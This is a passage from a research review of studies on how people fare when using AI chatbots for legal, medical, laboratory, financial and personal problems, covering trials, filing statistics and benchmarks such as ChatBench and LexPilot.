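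In the failed conversations, users often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number needed to solve a math problem. The opening message was not a near-exact version of the question in 69% of the failed conversations with GPT-4o and 58% of those with Llama. The researchers don't report the same percentages for successful conversations, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed to the failures.

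Kong and colleagues emphasize trust instead. In their model, a user weighs the AI's evidence against their own, and an ideal reasoner would discount only the part that the two share. They estimate that participants gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. Correcting this would have added only about 2.6 points to accuracy with GPT-4o, and almost nothing with Llama. They also assume that all the AI's evidence about a question reaches the user. When GPT-4o never stated an answer that it could have given, the user's apparent distrust may partly reflect missing information.

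### When users and models correct each other

In the answer-first condition, participants answered alone before talking to the chatbot. After the conversation, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and replaced 10% of their correct answers with wrong ones.

The net benefit depends on how much people already know. If a group answers a share p of questions correctly without help, these rates would change its accuracy by

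0.54 × (1 − p) − 0.10 × p

For p = 0.55, close to the average in this study, the gain is about 19 points, near the 21 that Kong and colleagues report. At p = 0.84 the gains and losses cancel out, and a group with a higher p would do worse with the chatbot. The rates would vary with the questions and the people, so 84% isn't a fixed threshold. But the same chatbot could plausibly help beginners while doing little for people who are usually right.

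Users also sometimes did better than the model alone. With Llama, assisted accuracy was higher than the model's free-text accuracy on 44% of questions and lower on 39%. With GPT-4o, it was higher on only 15% and lower on 57%. Chang and colleagues examined cases in which the user finished with the correct answer even though the model alone had been right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, which suggests that the user's way of asking helped. In about 10%, the model started with a wrong answer or none and reached the correct one later. In the rest, users had to choose the correct option without the model's support. Some surely knew the answer, but with four options, others would have guessed it.

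Riedl and Weidmann go further and argue that people and models together produce something that neither could alone. Their evidence includes gains on questions that a model couldn't solve by itself. But if they used the letter-only scores to identify those questions, the model could solve some of them by writing out its working. In one of the pilots for ChatBench, participants changed 66 answers from wrong to right, and 63 of those matched the chatbot's answer. The correct answer usually came from the model, though users may have had to draw it out.

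### Evidence from newer models

The nearest equivalent with stronger models is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested novices on difficult biology benchmarks. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models working alone still beat the assisted novices on most of the benchmarks. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. But the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early because a few participants had found questions from it online. Only ten people took the question-and-answer tests, so the study is better evidence for the general pattern than for any single score.

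Users have fewer mistakes to correct as models improve. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions of knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning and deception. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so even someone who always knew which to believe could have beaten the model by at most 8.9 percentage points.

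People may also catch fewer of the remaining mistakes once they have seen the model's suggestions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and false statements. On items that a Claude Sonnet model got wrong, unaided groups of three were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw three candidate answers from the model were right only 20.6% of the time. The groups who saw suggestions did better on items the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The paper does not treat this as a controlled test of cause and effect, and participants read fixed suggestions instead of holding a conversation. ChatBench's users could question a doubtful answer, which may have made mistakes easier to find.

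### What assigned questions leave out

ChatBench's participants could see the full question and its four possible answers. People asking about their own illness or debt have neither, so the study may well underestimate how much of a model's accuracy is lost in ordinary use. But people with something at stake might ask more follow-up questions than participants earning ten cents for each correct answer.

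The questions also covered a narrow range of subjects. Mathematics and physics questions have a definite answer that a user can sometimes check, and one missing number can make them unsolvable. A model can more often give a useful reply to an incomplete health or legal question, provided that it identifies what is missing and asks for it. The 21-point and 10-point errors therefore apply to two models from 2024 on these questions, and are not a sound basis for adjusting the benchmark score of a current medical or legal chatbot.

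## What is known about people who use AI for legal problems?

No randomized trial has yet reported whether laypeople who use AI get better results in their legal cases than similar people who don't. Researchers have instead counted court filings, read people's queries and stories, and tested models on written cases. Each kind of evidence covers only part of what happens between a legal problem and its outcome.

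Legal disputes make that outcome hard to study. In the Oxford trial, three doctors could agree on the right level of care before any participant answered. In law, the right step depends on where the person lives and what stage the dispute has reached. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, argues that generic AI tools are unreliable for court users for this reason. Deadlines can matter more than the merits. According to Stanford Law School, tenants who miss the deadline to answer an eviction suit often lose by default and can then be locked out of their homes. The opponent, who may have a lawyer, will also respond to whatever the chatbot helped to write. The result may arrive months later, so a person who has just sent a letter can't yet know whether the advice was good.

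### Trials that stop before the outcome

The closest study to a trial of legal outcomes concerns property tax. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 households in Dallas County, Texas. All could use a website explaining how to appeal their tax assessment, and a randomly chosen group also got a chatbot on the site. Offering the chatbot raised the share who filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. Of those offered the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the chatbot raised filing among those who used it by about 12 percentage points (9.1 / 0.78).

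This result shows an advantage over a purpose-built guide only in filing appeals, and an appeal that a chatbot encouraged can still fail. The trial's registration, Holz's *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (2026), makes filing the main outcome and lists the success of appeals only as a possible additional outcome. The increase in filing was smaller among less-advantaged households. With about 320 households in each group, the true average effect could plausibly be between about 1 and 17 points.

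Trials that follow people further are under way. *AI and Human Guidance in Labor Conciliation* (Seira, 2025) is a registered trial with more than 4,000 dismissed workers in Mexico City, who must try to settle with their employers before they can sue. One group gets no extra information, one gets a two-minute video, and two get the video plus help from either a law student or an LLM. The outcomes include whether workers settle and for how much. Comparing the groups could show what the LLM adds to the video and how its help compares with a law student's. The registration lists no results. In Los Angeles, Bernal and Caspi (2026) plan to count default judgments and dismissals among tenants facing eviction, as described in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*. Stanford University (2026) has announced funding for work there that includes AI checks for errors.

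Completed trials of AI in legal analysis mostly involve people with legal training. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave law students realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, tested 164 law students on an exam that asked them to spot the legal issues in a case. Laypeople can't be expected to spot those issues, so we can't learn much about the public from either result.

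### More people in court without a lawyer

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings and found that plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and in 16.94% afterwards. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found nearly the same rise in a larger set of records.

The rise in filings may have causes other than AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that it began in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing and more people were falling behind on payments. In 2025, federal agencies also dropped many of the enforcement actions that had protected people who couldn't afford to sue.

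Two findings count against hardship as the main explanation for the rise in self-representation. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't pay, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, despite a deep recession. The share then rose most in suits that require a lot of drafting and fell in social security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Georgetown Law puts the self-represented share at 14% in 2012, so the two sources presumably count different cases. AI probably brought more people to court, but these records don't show who used it.

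Results in self-represented cases have changed much less than the number of filings. According to Shah and Levy's figures, reported in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before AI and have dismissed 63% since. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and self-represented litigants still win fewer than 1% of cases.

Cohen-Sasson also tried to identify complaints that people had written with AI. The method scores each text for even sentence length, varied vocabulary and words that AI overuses, and flags those with a high combined score. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score high, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts that baseline and estimates that people used AI for 13.9% of later complaints not written on a court form. Flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.01 citations per thousand words against 4.40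 for the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest.

These figures do not show that AI made the cases worse. People with weak claims may be more likely to use AI, since a lawyer might have turned them away. Timing may matter too. The share of flagged complaints rose steadily through 2025, so flagged cases are newer on average, and if a new case has already ended, it is likely that a judge dismissed it early. The figures also do not show what would have happened to the same people without AI. Some would have filed a worse complaint, and others would never have filed. Cohen-Sasson notes that more people win if more people file and the win rate holds steady.

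### What people tell a chatbot about their case

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether legal training affects which facts people report. They recruited 16 undergraduates in China, eight who studied law and eight with no legal background. Each participant had two minutes to read the facts and claims of a real civil case. The researchers then hid the material and had each participant write to a legal assistant as the plaintiff, asking whether the court would support the claims.

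The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important to the dispute, and the laypeople included 68.1%. Their messages were of similar length, at about 174 and 158 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the laypeople mostly wrote about other things rather than writing less. With eight people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The task also mixes memory with judgement, because a law student may remember a contract date better if they know why it matters. People with a real dispute have lived through the facts and won't forget them within two minutes, but they still have to guess which ones will matter to a court.

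The researchers also gave three models consultations that lacked a decisive fact. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of the responses explicitly mentioned that information was missing, while 34.4% to 41.3% simply predicted the verdict.

In 2023 Frank Bold, a Czech group that runs a legal counselling centre, let the public ask GPT-4 questions through its website. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, analysed 3,847 queries from 1,252 users and found that about 70% contained no facts about the user's situation. Half of the queries were 117 characters or shorter.

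Some of the 70% of queries that gave no facts may not have needed any. About 65% of all queries asked for information about the law, such as what an easement is, and many such questions can be answered without personal facts. The worrying queries are those that asked for advice without describing the situation. Kuk and Harasta don't count these directly, but their totals set limits. There were 1,349 requests for advice and only 1,153 queries with facts, so at least 196 requests for advice had none. At least 129 requests for advice did include facts, so at most 1,220 did not. The worrying queries therefore make up between 5% and 32% of the total, assuming that GPT-4o classified the queries correctly, which nobody checked.

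The website also allowed only one question and one answer, so users couldn't add a missing fact later and GPT-4 couldn't prompt them for it. Some users pasted in whole documents and email histories, including a lot of personal information. Kuk and Harasta suspect that these users were afraid of leaving out something essential.

### The LexPilot benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark with three tasks to test whether newer models can recover missing facts by asking questions. They wrote two versions of a consultation for each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one complete and one without the facts the dispute depended on. Legal experts checked both versions.

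A model must first classify the account as complete or incomplete. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance on complete accounts with performance on incomplete ones. Next, the model must generate questions about the missing information. It passed if at least one question over two rounds was relevant and answerable. Claude Opus 5 still failed in about 26% of cases. Finally, the model must predict whether the court supported, partially supported or dismissed each claim.

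For the predictions, the researchers used a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the court, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Predicting "dismissed" for a claim the court fully supported counts four times as heavily as an error of one category. The table shows the three strongest general models and what share of the loss from missing facts each recovered by asking questions.

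| Model (2026) | Incomplete account | After asking questions | Complete account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 | 30% |

Asking questions improved the scores of eight of the ten models tested, but none scored as high as it had with the complete account. The quality of the questions mattered a lot. In a further test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after a conversation that brought out the missing facts and 0.386 after one that didn't, which was lower than its score when it asked nothing. An irrelevant exchange may make a model more confident that it has all the facts, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

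No layperson took part in the benchmark. Another model played the user and answered cooperatively from a list of facts, whereas a real claimant might misunderstand the question or not have the document. Every incomplete account was designed to lack a decisive fact. The scores therefore show that 2026 models still lose much of their accuracy when key facts are missing, but not how often this happens to real users. Even with a complete account, the models' agreement with the courts was far from perfect, so asking better questions would solve only part of the problem.

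### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

People often can't tell whether legal advice came from a lawyer or a model, and they may prefer the model's. In an article for Stuff, researchers describe three experiments with 288 people. Participants were more willing to act on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from lawyers when they didn't know the source, and about equally willing to act on either when they did. Lawyers Weekly reports that in the third experiment, participants tried to tell the two apart and scored 0.59 on average, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. Joshua Krook, one of the researchers, told the publication that people may like the model's concise answers and sophisticated language.

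Neither quality makes advice correct, and in the Oxford trial too, users' approval was no sign that a model had helped them.

The same problem affects the stories people post online. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 stories on Reddit from people who had used AI for a real legal matter between January 2023 and January 2026. About 90% of the stories mention ChatGPT, and in 77% the AI drafted a document. Favourable stories far outnumber adverse ones. Owens and colleagues report a ratio of about 20 to 1, though their breakdown by type of opponent implies about 11 to 1 (53 favourable and 5 adverse).

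Such a ratio depends on who chooses to post as well as on who succeeds:

Ratio among posts = ratio among all users × (share of successful users who post ÷ share of unsuccessful users who post)

Reddit accounts can't be used to estimate how often AI users succeed, because nobody knows how likely people are to post after a success or a failure. If half of AI users succeeded, and one in 50 of them wrote about it compared with one in 1,000 of those who failed, Reddit would show 20 successes for every failure. The accounts also can't establish that AI caused a success, because a landlord who returned a deposit might have done so after an ordinary letter. Nobody verified the outcomes, and Owens and colleagues warn that some posts may be covert advertising.

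The accounts are more useful for showing how AI might help or harm. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Several others said that a letter written like a lawyer's made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. A letter could have this effect even if its legal argument was poor, particularly if the recipient had no lawyer to check it. Consistent with this, 9 of the 18 people whose opponent had no lawyer told a favourable story, compared with 8 of the 31 whose opponent had one. Another user nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant after the AI invented a court address.

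Only 17.3% of the accounts mention an independent check of the advice, such as asking a lawyer or consulting an official source, though others may have checked without saying so. In the UK survey, JUSTICE found that people who had used a chatbot for a dispute drew on 3.7 sources on average, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone. However, 33.9% of the chatbot users had consulted a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of other people with disputes.

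### Who may give legal advice

US states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law. The details vary, but generally anyone may provide legal information, while only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. For example, a website can explain how bankruptcy works, but someone without a licence can't tell a homeowner to file for it. Lawyers owe their clients competence and confidentiality, and clients can sue them for malpractice, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice has none of these protections.

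It is unsettled how the rules against practising law without a licence apply to software. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1999 federal court ruling that a program for writing wills and similar documents was practising law. Texas legislators responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. In a current case, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. Some reformers want to relax the rules because many people can't afford a lawyer, and some evidence supports their position. Lawyers file more of the complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and most enforcement officials report few serious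 injuries to consumers in a given year.

Escher and colleagues measured how often chatbots give individual legal advice. They took 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. For each case, they described the client's situation in the first person and wrote three requests for the kind of help the court had ruled only a lawyer could give. They sent these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, and 58.4% of the 26,910 replies gave individual legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1.

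The audit's 58.4% figure isn't the rate in everyday use, because the requests were designed to draw out legal advice. A model also labelled the replies, and its labels matched the human experts' labels less closely than the experts' labels matched each other. More importantly, a reply can count as unauthorized advice and still be correct. The figure measures only how often chatbots give such advice, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score without helping anyone.

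Newer models gave advice more often, and company policy may be one reason. Anthropic's published principles for its models once included an instruction to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice, but the company removed it in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways. Most replies (81%) still suggested a lawyer or legal aid organization. These referrals became less common after the first message, when a user may already be relying on the chatbot's plan.

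Escher and colleagues had four attorneys read ten conversations each. The attorneys found some replies incomplete, misleading or dangerous. In conversations about car accidents, chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. Homeowners who asked how to stop a foreclosure sale got legal tactics, such as filing for bankruptcy. One attorney objected that the chatbots should have found out about the homeowners' finances first, because some might do better to gain time and sell the house themselves. In immigration cases, an incomplete set of forms can lead to a refusal, and a missed deadline may be impossible to undo. The attorneys approved of some things, such as lists of places to get help. Forty conversations are too few to show how often each problem occurs, and nobody followed the advice, so the harms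 the attorneys describe are predictions.

Courts that offer their own chatbots face similar problems, even when the chatbots are meant only to provide information. The software vendor remio reports that the Alaska court system's assistant, AVA, directed people to resources that didn't exist, and that having it retrieve source documents didn't solve its accuracy problems. A vendor's blog is weak evidence of how serious or frequent the errors were. But people have less reason to doubt a wrong address or a nonexistent service when it comes from a court's own website than when it comes from a general chatbot, and they may lose days before a deadline discovering the error.

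## What happens when people must act on the advice?

Getting the right answer from a chatbot is only the first of several steps towards a better outcome. The woman with the swollen calf may learn that a blood clot is possible (knowing), conclude that she should go to hospital this evening (deciding), and then go (doing). Whether her health improves (benefiting) also depends on what the hospital finds and how it treats her. The Oxford trial and ChatBench both stopped when participants submitted an answer, so neither could measure the later stages.

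When people must act on a model's advice, they may not benefit from it because they run out of time, skip steps or lack the skill. But acting can also reveal mistakes they would never discover when answering written questions about a vignette. If an experiment fails, for example, they can go back to the chatbot and try again.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Scores like this raised the concern that models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models gave novices practical skills. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025.

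Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had eight weeks of daily four-hour sessions to complete five tasks representing stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk. Participants received goals but no instructions, and nobody could help them.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked requests can't explain the result. Scorers did not know which group the work came from.

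Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports how many people completed all three "core" tasks, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome. Four people in the LLM group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). On most of the individual tasks, however, the LLM group had the higher completion rate.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs (mid-2025) |
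|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The strongest sign that the LLM helped was in cell culture, where the LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the LLM group and 62.5% of the internet group completed that task, a difference that chance would not easily explain. But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that one will show a clear difference by chance.

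Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the LLM group. But the steps come in sequence, and someone who starts a task early and gets far into it adds to the count at every step along the way, so these results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The evidence is still stronger for faster progress than for more completed tasks.

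### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. In the LLM group, about 14 people succeeded at virus production and about 12 at cloning, but only four at both. In the internet group, about nine succeeded at virus production and 14 at cloning, and five at both. The internet group did better on the main outcome only because the people who succeeded at one task happened to be the same people who succeeded at the other more often than in the LLM group.

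The completion rate in the LLM group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting completions to about a quarter or raising them more than two and a half times. The researchers had expected completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the LLM group. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

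The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold) from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with LLMs, with an interval from 15% to 52%. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, and a very large one is unlikely. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

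Even so, forecasters had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main outcome. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The forecasters overestimated novices in general as well as the models, so benchmark scores can't be the only thing that misled them.

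### What the laboratory participants thought of the models

The LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day but became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. The internet group, meanwhile, became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single LLM. This makes sense for manual work, since a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

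The laboratory participants may have become more sceptical of LLMs because they could see their own work fail. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing to recommend LLMs even though the model hadn't helped them. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got sequences and materials wrong in cloning. The LLM group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were no more likely to be correct.

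Participants may also have missed some of what the models could do. For example, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work. METR points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may underestimate what more practised users would achieve. But people who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

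### Biology tasks at a computer

The gains were much larger in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices worked at a computer with some of the same models. The assisted novices were about 3.5 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, repeats that figure, but it is an odds ratio.

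The novices with an LLM did better than those without one on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and beat experts who had no LLM on three of the four sets that experts also took. On the eighth set, novices did about equally well with or without the LLM. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start of that set, so the researchers suggest that the LLM helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source. They cannot be sure, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task.

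The review concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is reasonable because both studies compared LLMs with the internet alone and used similar models. The effect sizes are harder to compare. If 55% of people already succeed at a task, as in cell culture, no model can make success 3.5 times as likely. The studies also differed in participants, scoring and time limits.

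Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, so their study shows both an interaction gap and uplift. The laboratory study can measure only uplift, because a chatbot can't handle cells and so there is no model-alone accuracy to compare with. A score on a virology benchmark can't substitute for that accuracy.

The novices also had little sense of when their on-screen answers were wrong. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with LLMs and about 35% without. The LLMs improved both accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), but people this overconfident could easily act on a wrong answer.

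### Personal advice and well-being

Most people ask chatbots about things they can act on without laboratory skills. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tracked 2,302 UK adults for two to three weeks after a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants in the advice groups discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests with the same model.

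At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations also contained suggestions. People did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice.

People who followed the advice did not end up noticeably better off than the control group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who said they had followed the advice did improve more than those who hadn't, but so did control participants who followed suggestions about their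 hobbies. Those who followed suggestions in either group may have been more motivated to change something in their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Everyone in the trial, including the control group, talked to GPT-4o, so it compares two kinds of conversation and can't show how either group would have felt without one. The researchers also didn't check whether people did what they reported doing. General well-being may also be too broad a measure to capture the benefit of a single piece of advice. Someone who finally books an eye test because of a chatbot has gained something, but probably won't score better on a depression questionnaire two weeks later.

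The trial offers some reassurance about harm, because the share of people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clinically significant was similar in every group. But a filter removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. The conversations were also short, and the participants came from the general population, so the result doesn't cover people in crisis or those who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

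### Business profits and tax appeals

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a randomized trial in Kenya that gave some small business owners a GPT-4 assistant and measured their revenues and profits. It found no detectable effect on average. But businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

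Owners who gained and owners who lost asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice. Their results appear to have differed because they chose to carry out different suggestions. A chatbot may suggest a price cut, a new product and more advertising, and the owner has to know which of these suits the shop. If that explanation is right, grading the assistant's replies would have missed the problem. However, results for subgroups are less certain than averages, and a GPT-4 assistant is old by current standards.

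In the Dallas property tax trial, a chatbot led more households to file their own appeal, and it also seems to have helped them make judgements about their case. According to a summary of the full paper by Holz and colleagues, households with the chatbot spent 17.3 minutes on the website, compared with 12.1 for those without the chatbot. They relied less on the ready-made reports and uploaded their own evidence more often. The chatbot helped them work out, for instance, which neighbouring homes best supported their case.

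In a related survey, 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT. Some households without the website's chatbot probably did the same, so the trial measures what a specialized chatbot adds to other AI use, not the total effect of AI.

It is still unclear whether the extra appeals lowered anyone's tax bill. They might be weaker than the appeals people would have filed anyway, and so less likely to succeed, or they might come from people with strong cases who had found the process too confusing.

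### Public benefits and savings advice

Research on public benefits has mostly measured people's decisions rather than what happens when they act on them. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance scheme. The caseworkers aren't laypeople, but they cover many schemes and can't be experts in all of them. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

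A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a suggested answer from a supposed chatbot. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and varied how many were right.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by up to 27 percentage points, but caseworkers still got about a quarter of the questions wrong even when the suggestions were nearly perfect. Their accuracy hardly rose once the suggestions were more than about 80% accurate. On the questions that caseworkers found easiest without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

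No real client depended on these answers. A caseworker who wrongly rules out a deduction could reduce a family's food assistance, but might also check the manual before advising a client. The researchers asked participants not to use other tools. The results show how advice affects decisions under those conditions, not how much food assistance families would gain or lose.

The evidence on savings and investments stops even earlier, before people decide whether to follow the advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 prompts that people had written themselves and calculated what would happen if those people followed its recommendations. Most would have larger savings and a more diversified mix of shares, and would keep a smaller proportion of their investments in shares as they aged, much as economic theory recommends. But saving more means spending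 less every month, and people can agree with the advice without ever following it. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that we know very little about whether people act on financial advice from AI.

### How far each study followed people

The studies differ in the furthest stage they observed, and the table gives the measure each one used there.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
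| Choukhmane and colleagues | The advice and its calculated effects | Advice only |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Caseworkers' answers about SNAP rules | Deciding |
| Zhang and colleagues (biology) | Answers and work done at a computer | Knowing and some doing |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed laboratory tasks | Doing |
| Holz and colleagues | Tax appeals filed | Doing |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Reported actions and well-being | Benefiting |
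| *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* | Revenues and profits | Benefiting |

A finding of "no effect" is harder to interpret when people must act on the advice. If people with a chatbot answer a question no better than people without it, the chatbot probably didn't help. But if their profits or well-being are no better, the advice may have been poor, they may have carried it out badly, or it may have helped a little while rent, illness or the weather mattered far more. Outcomes like profits are closest to what people care about, but so many other things affect them that a trial needs many participants to detect a chatbot's effect.

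## Why do models not get the facts they need?

When people talk to a chatbot, the correct answer often never comes up, even if the model would give it when shown the whole case. This happened in about a third of the Oxford trial's conversations with GPT-4o, and in most of the ChatBench conversations that failed on questions the model always got right alone. One reason is that the model lacks the facts it needs. Users leave them out, the model doesn't ask for them, or it settles on an answer before users mention them.

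### A patient who suspects food poisoning

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" into ChatGPT. The patient has diabetes, has been vomiting since last night, is thirsty and tired, and has skipped an insulin injection because of not eating. The patient then develops abdominal pain and strange breathing. Together these facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. It needs urgent treatment.

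The patient mentions only the vomiting in the first message and has no obvious reason to add the skipped insulin, thirst and tiredness. Skipping insulin can seem sensible to someone who isn't eating, and thirst and tiredness are expected after a night of vomiting.

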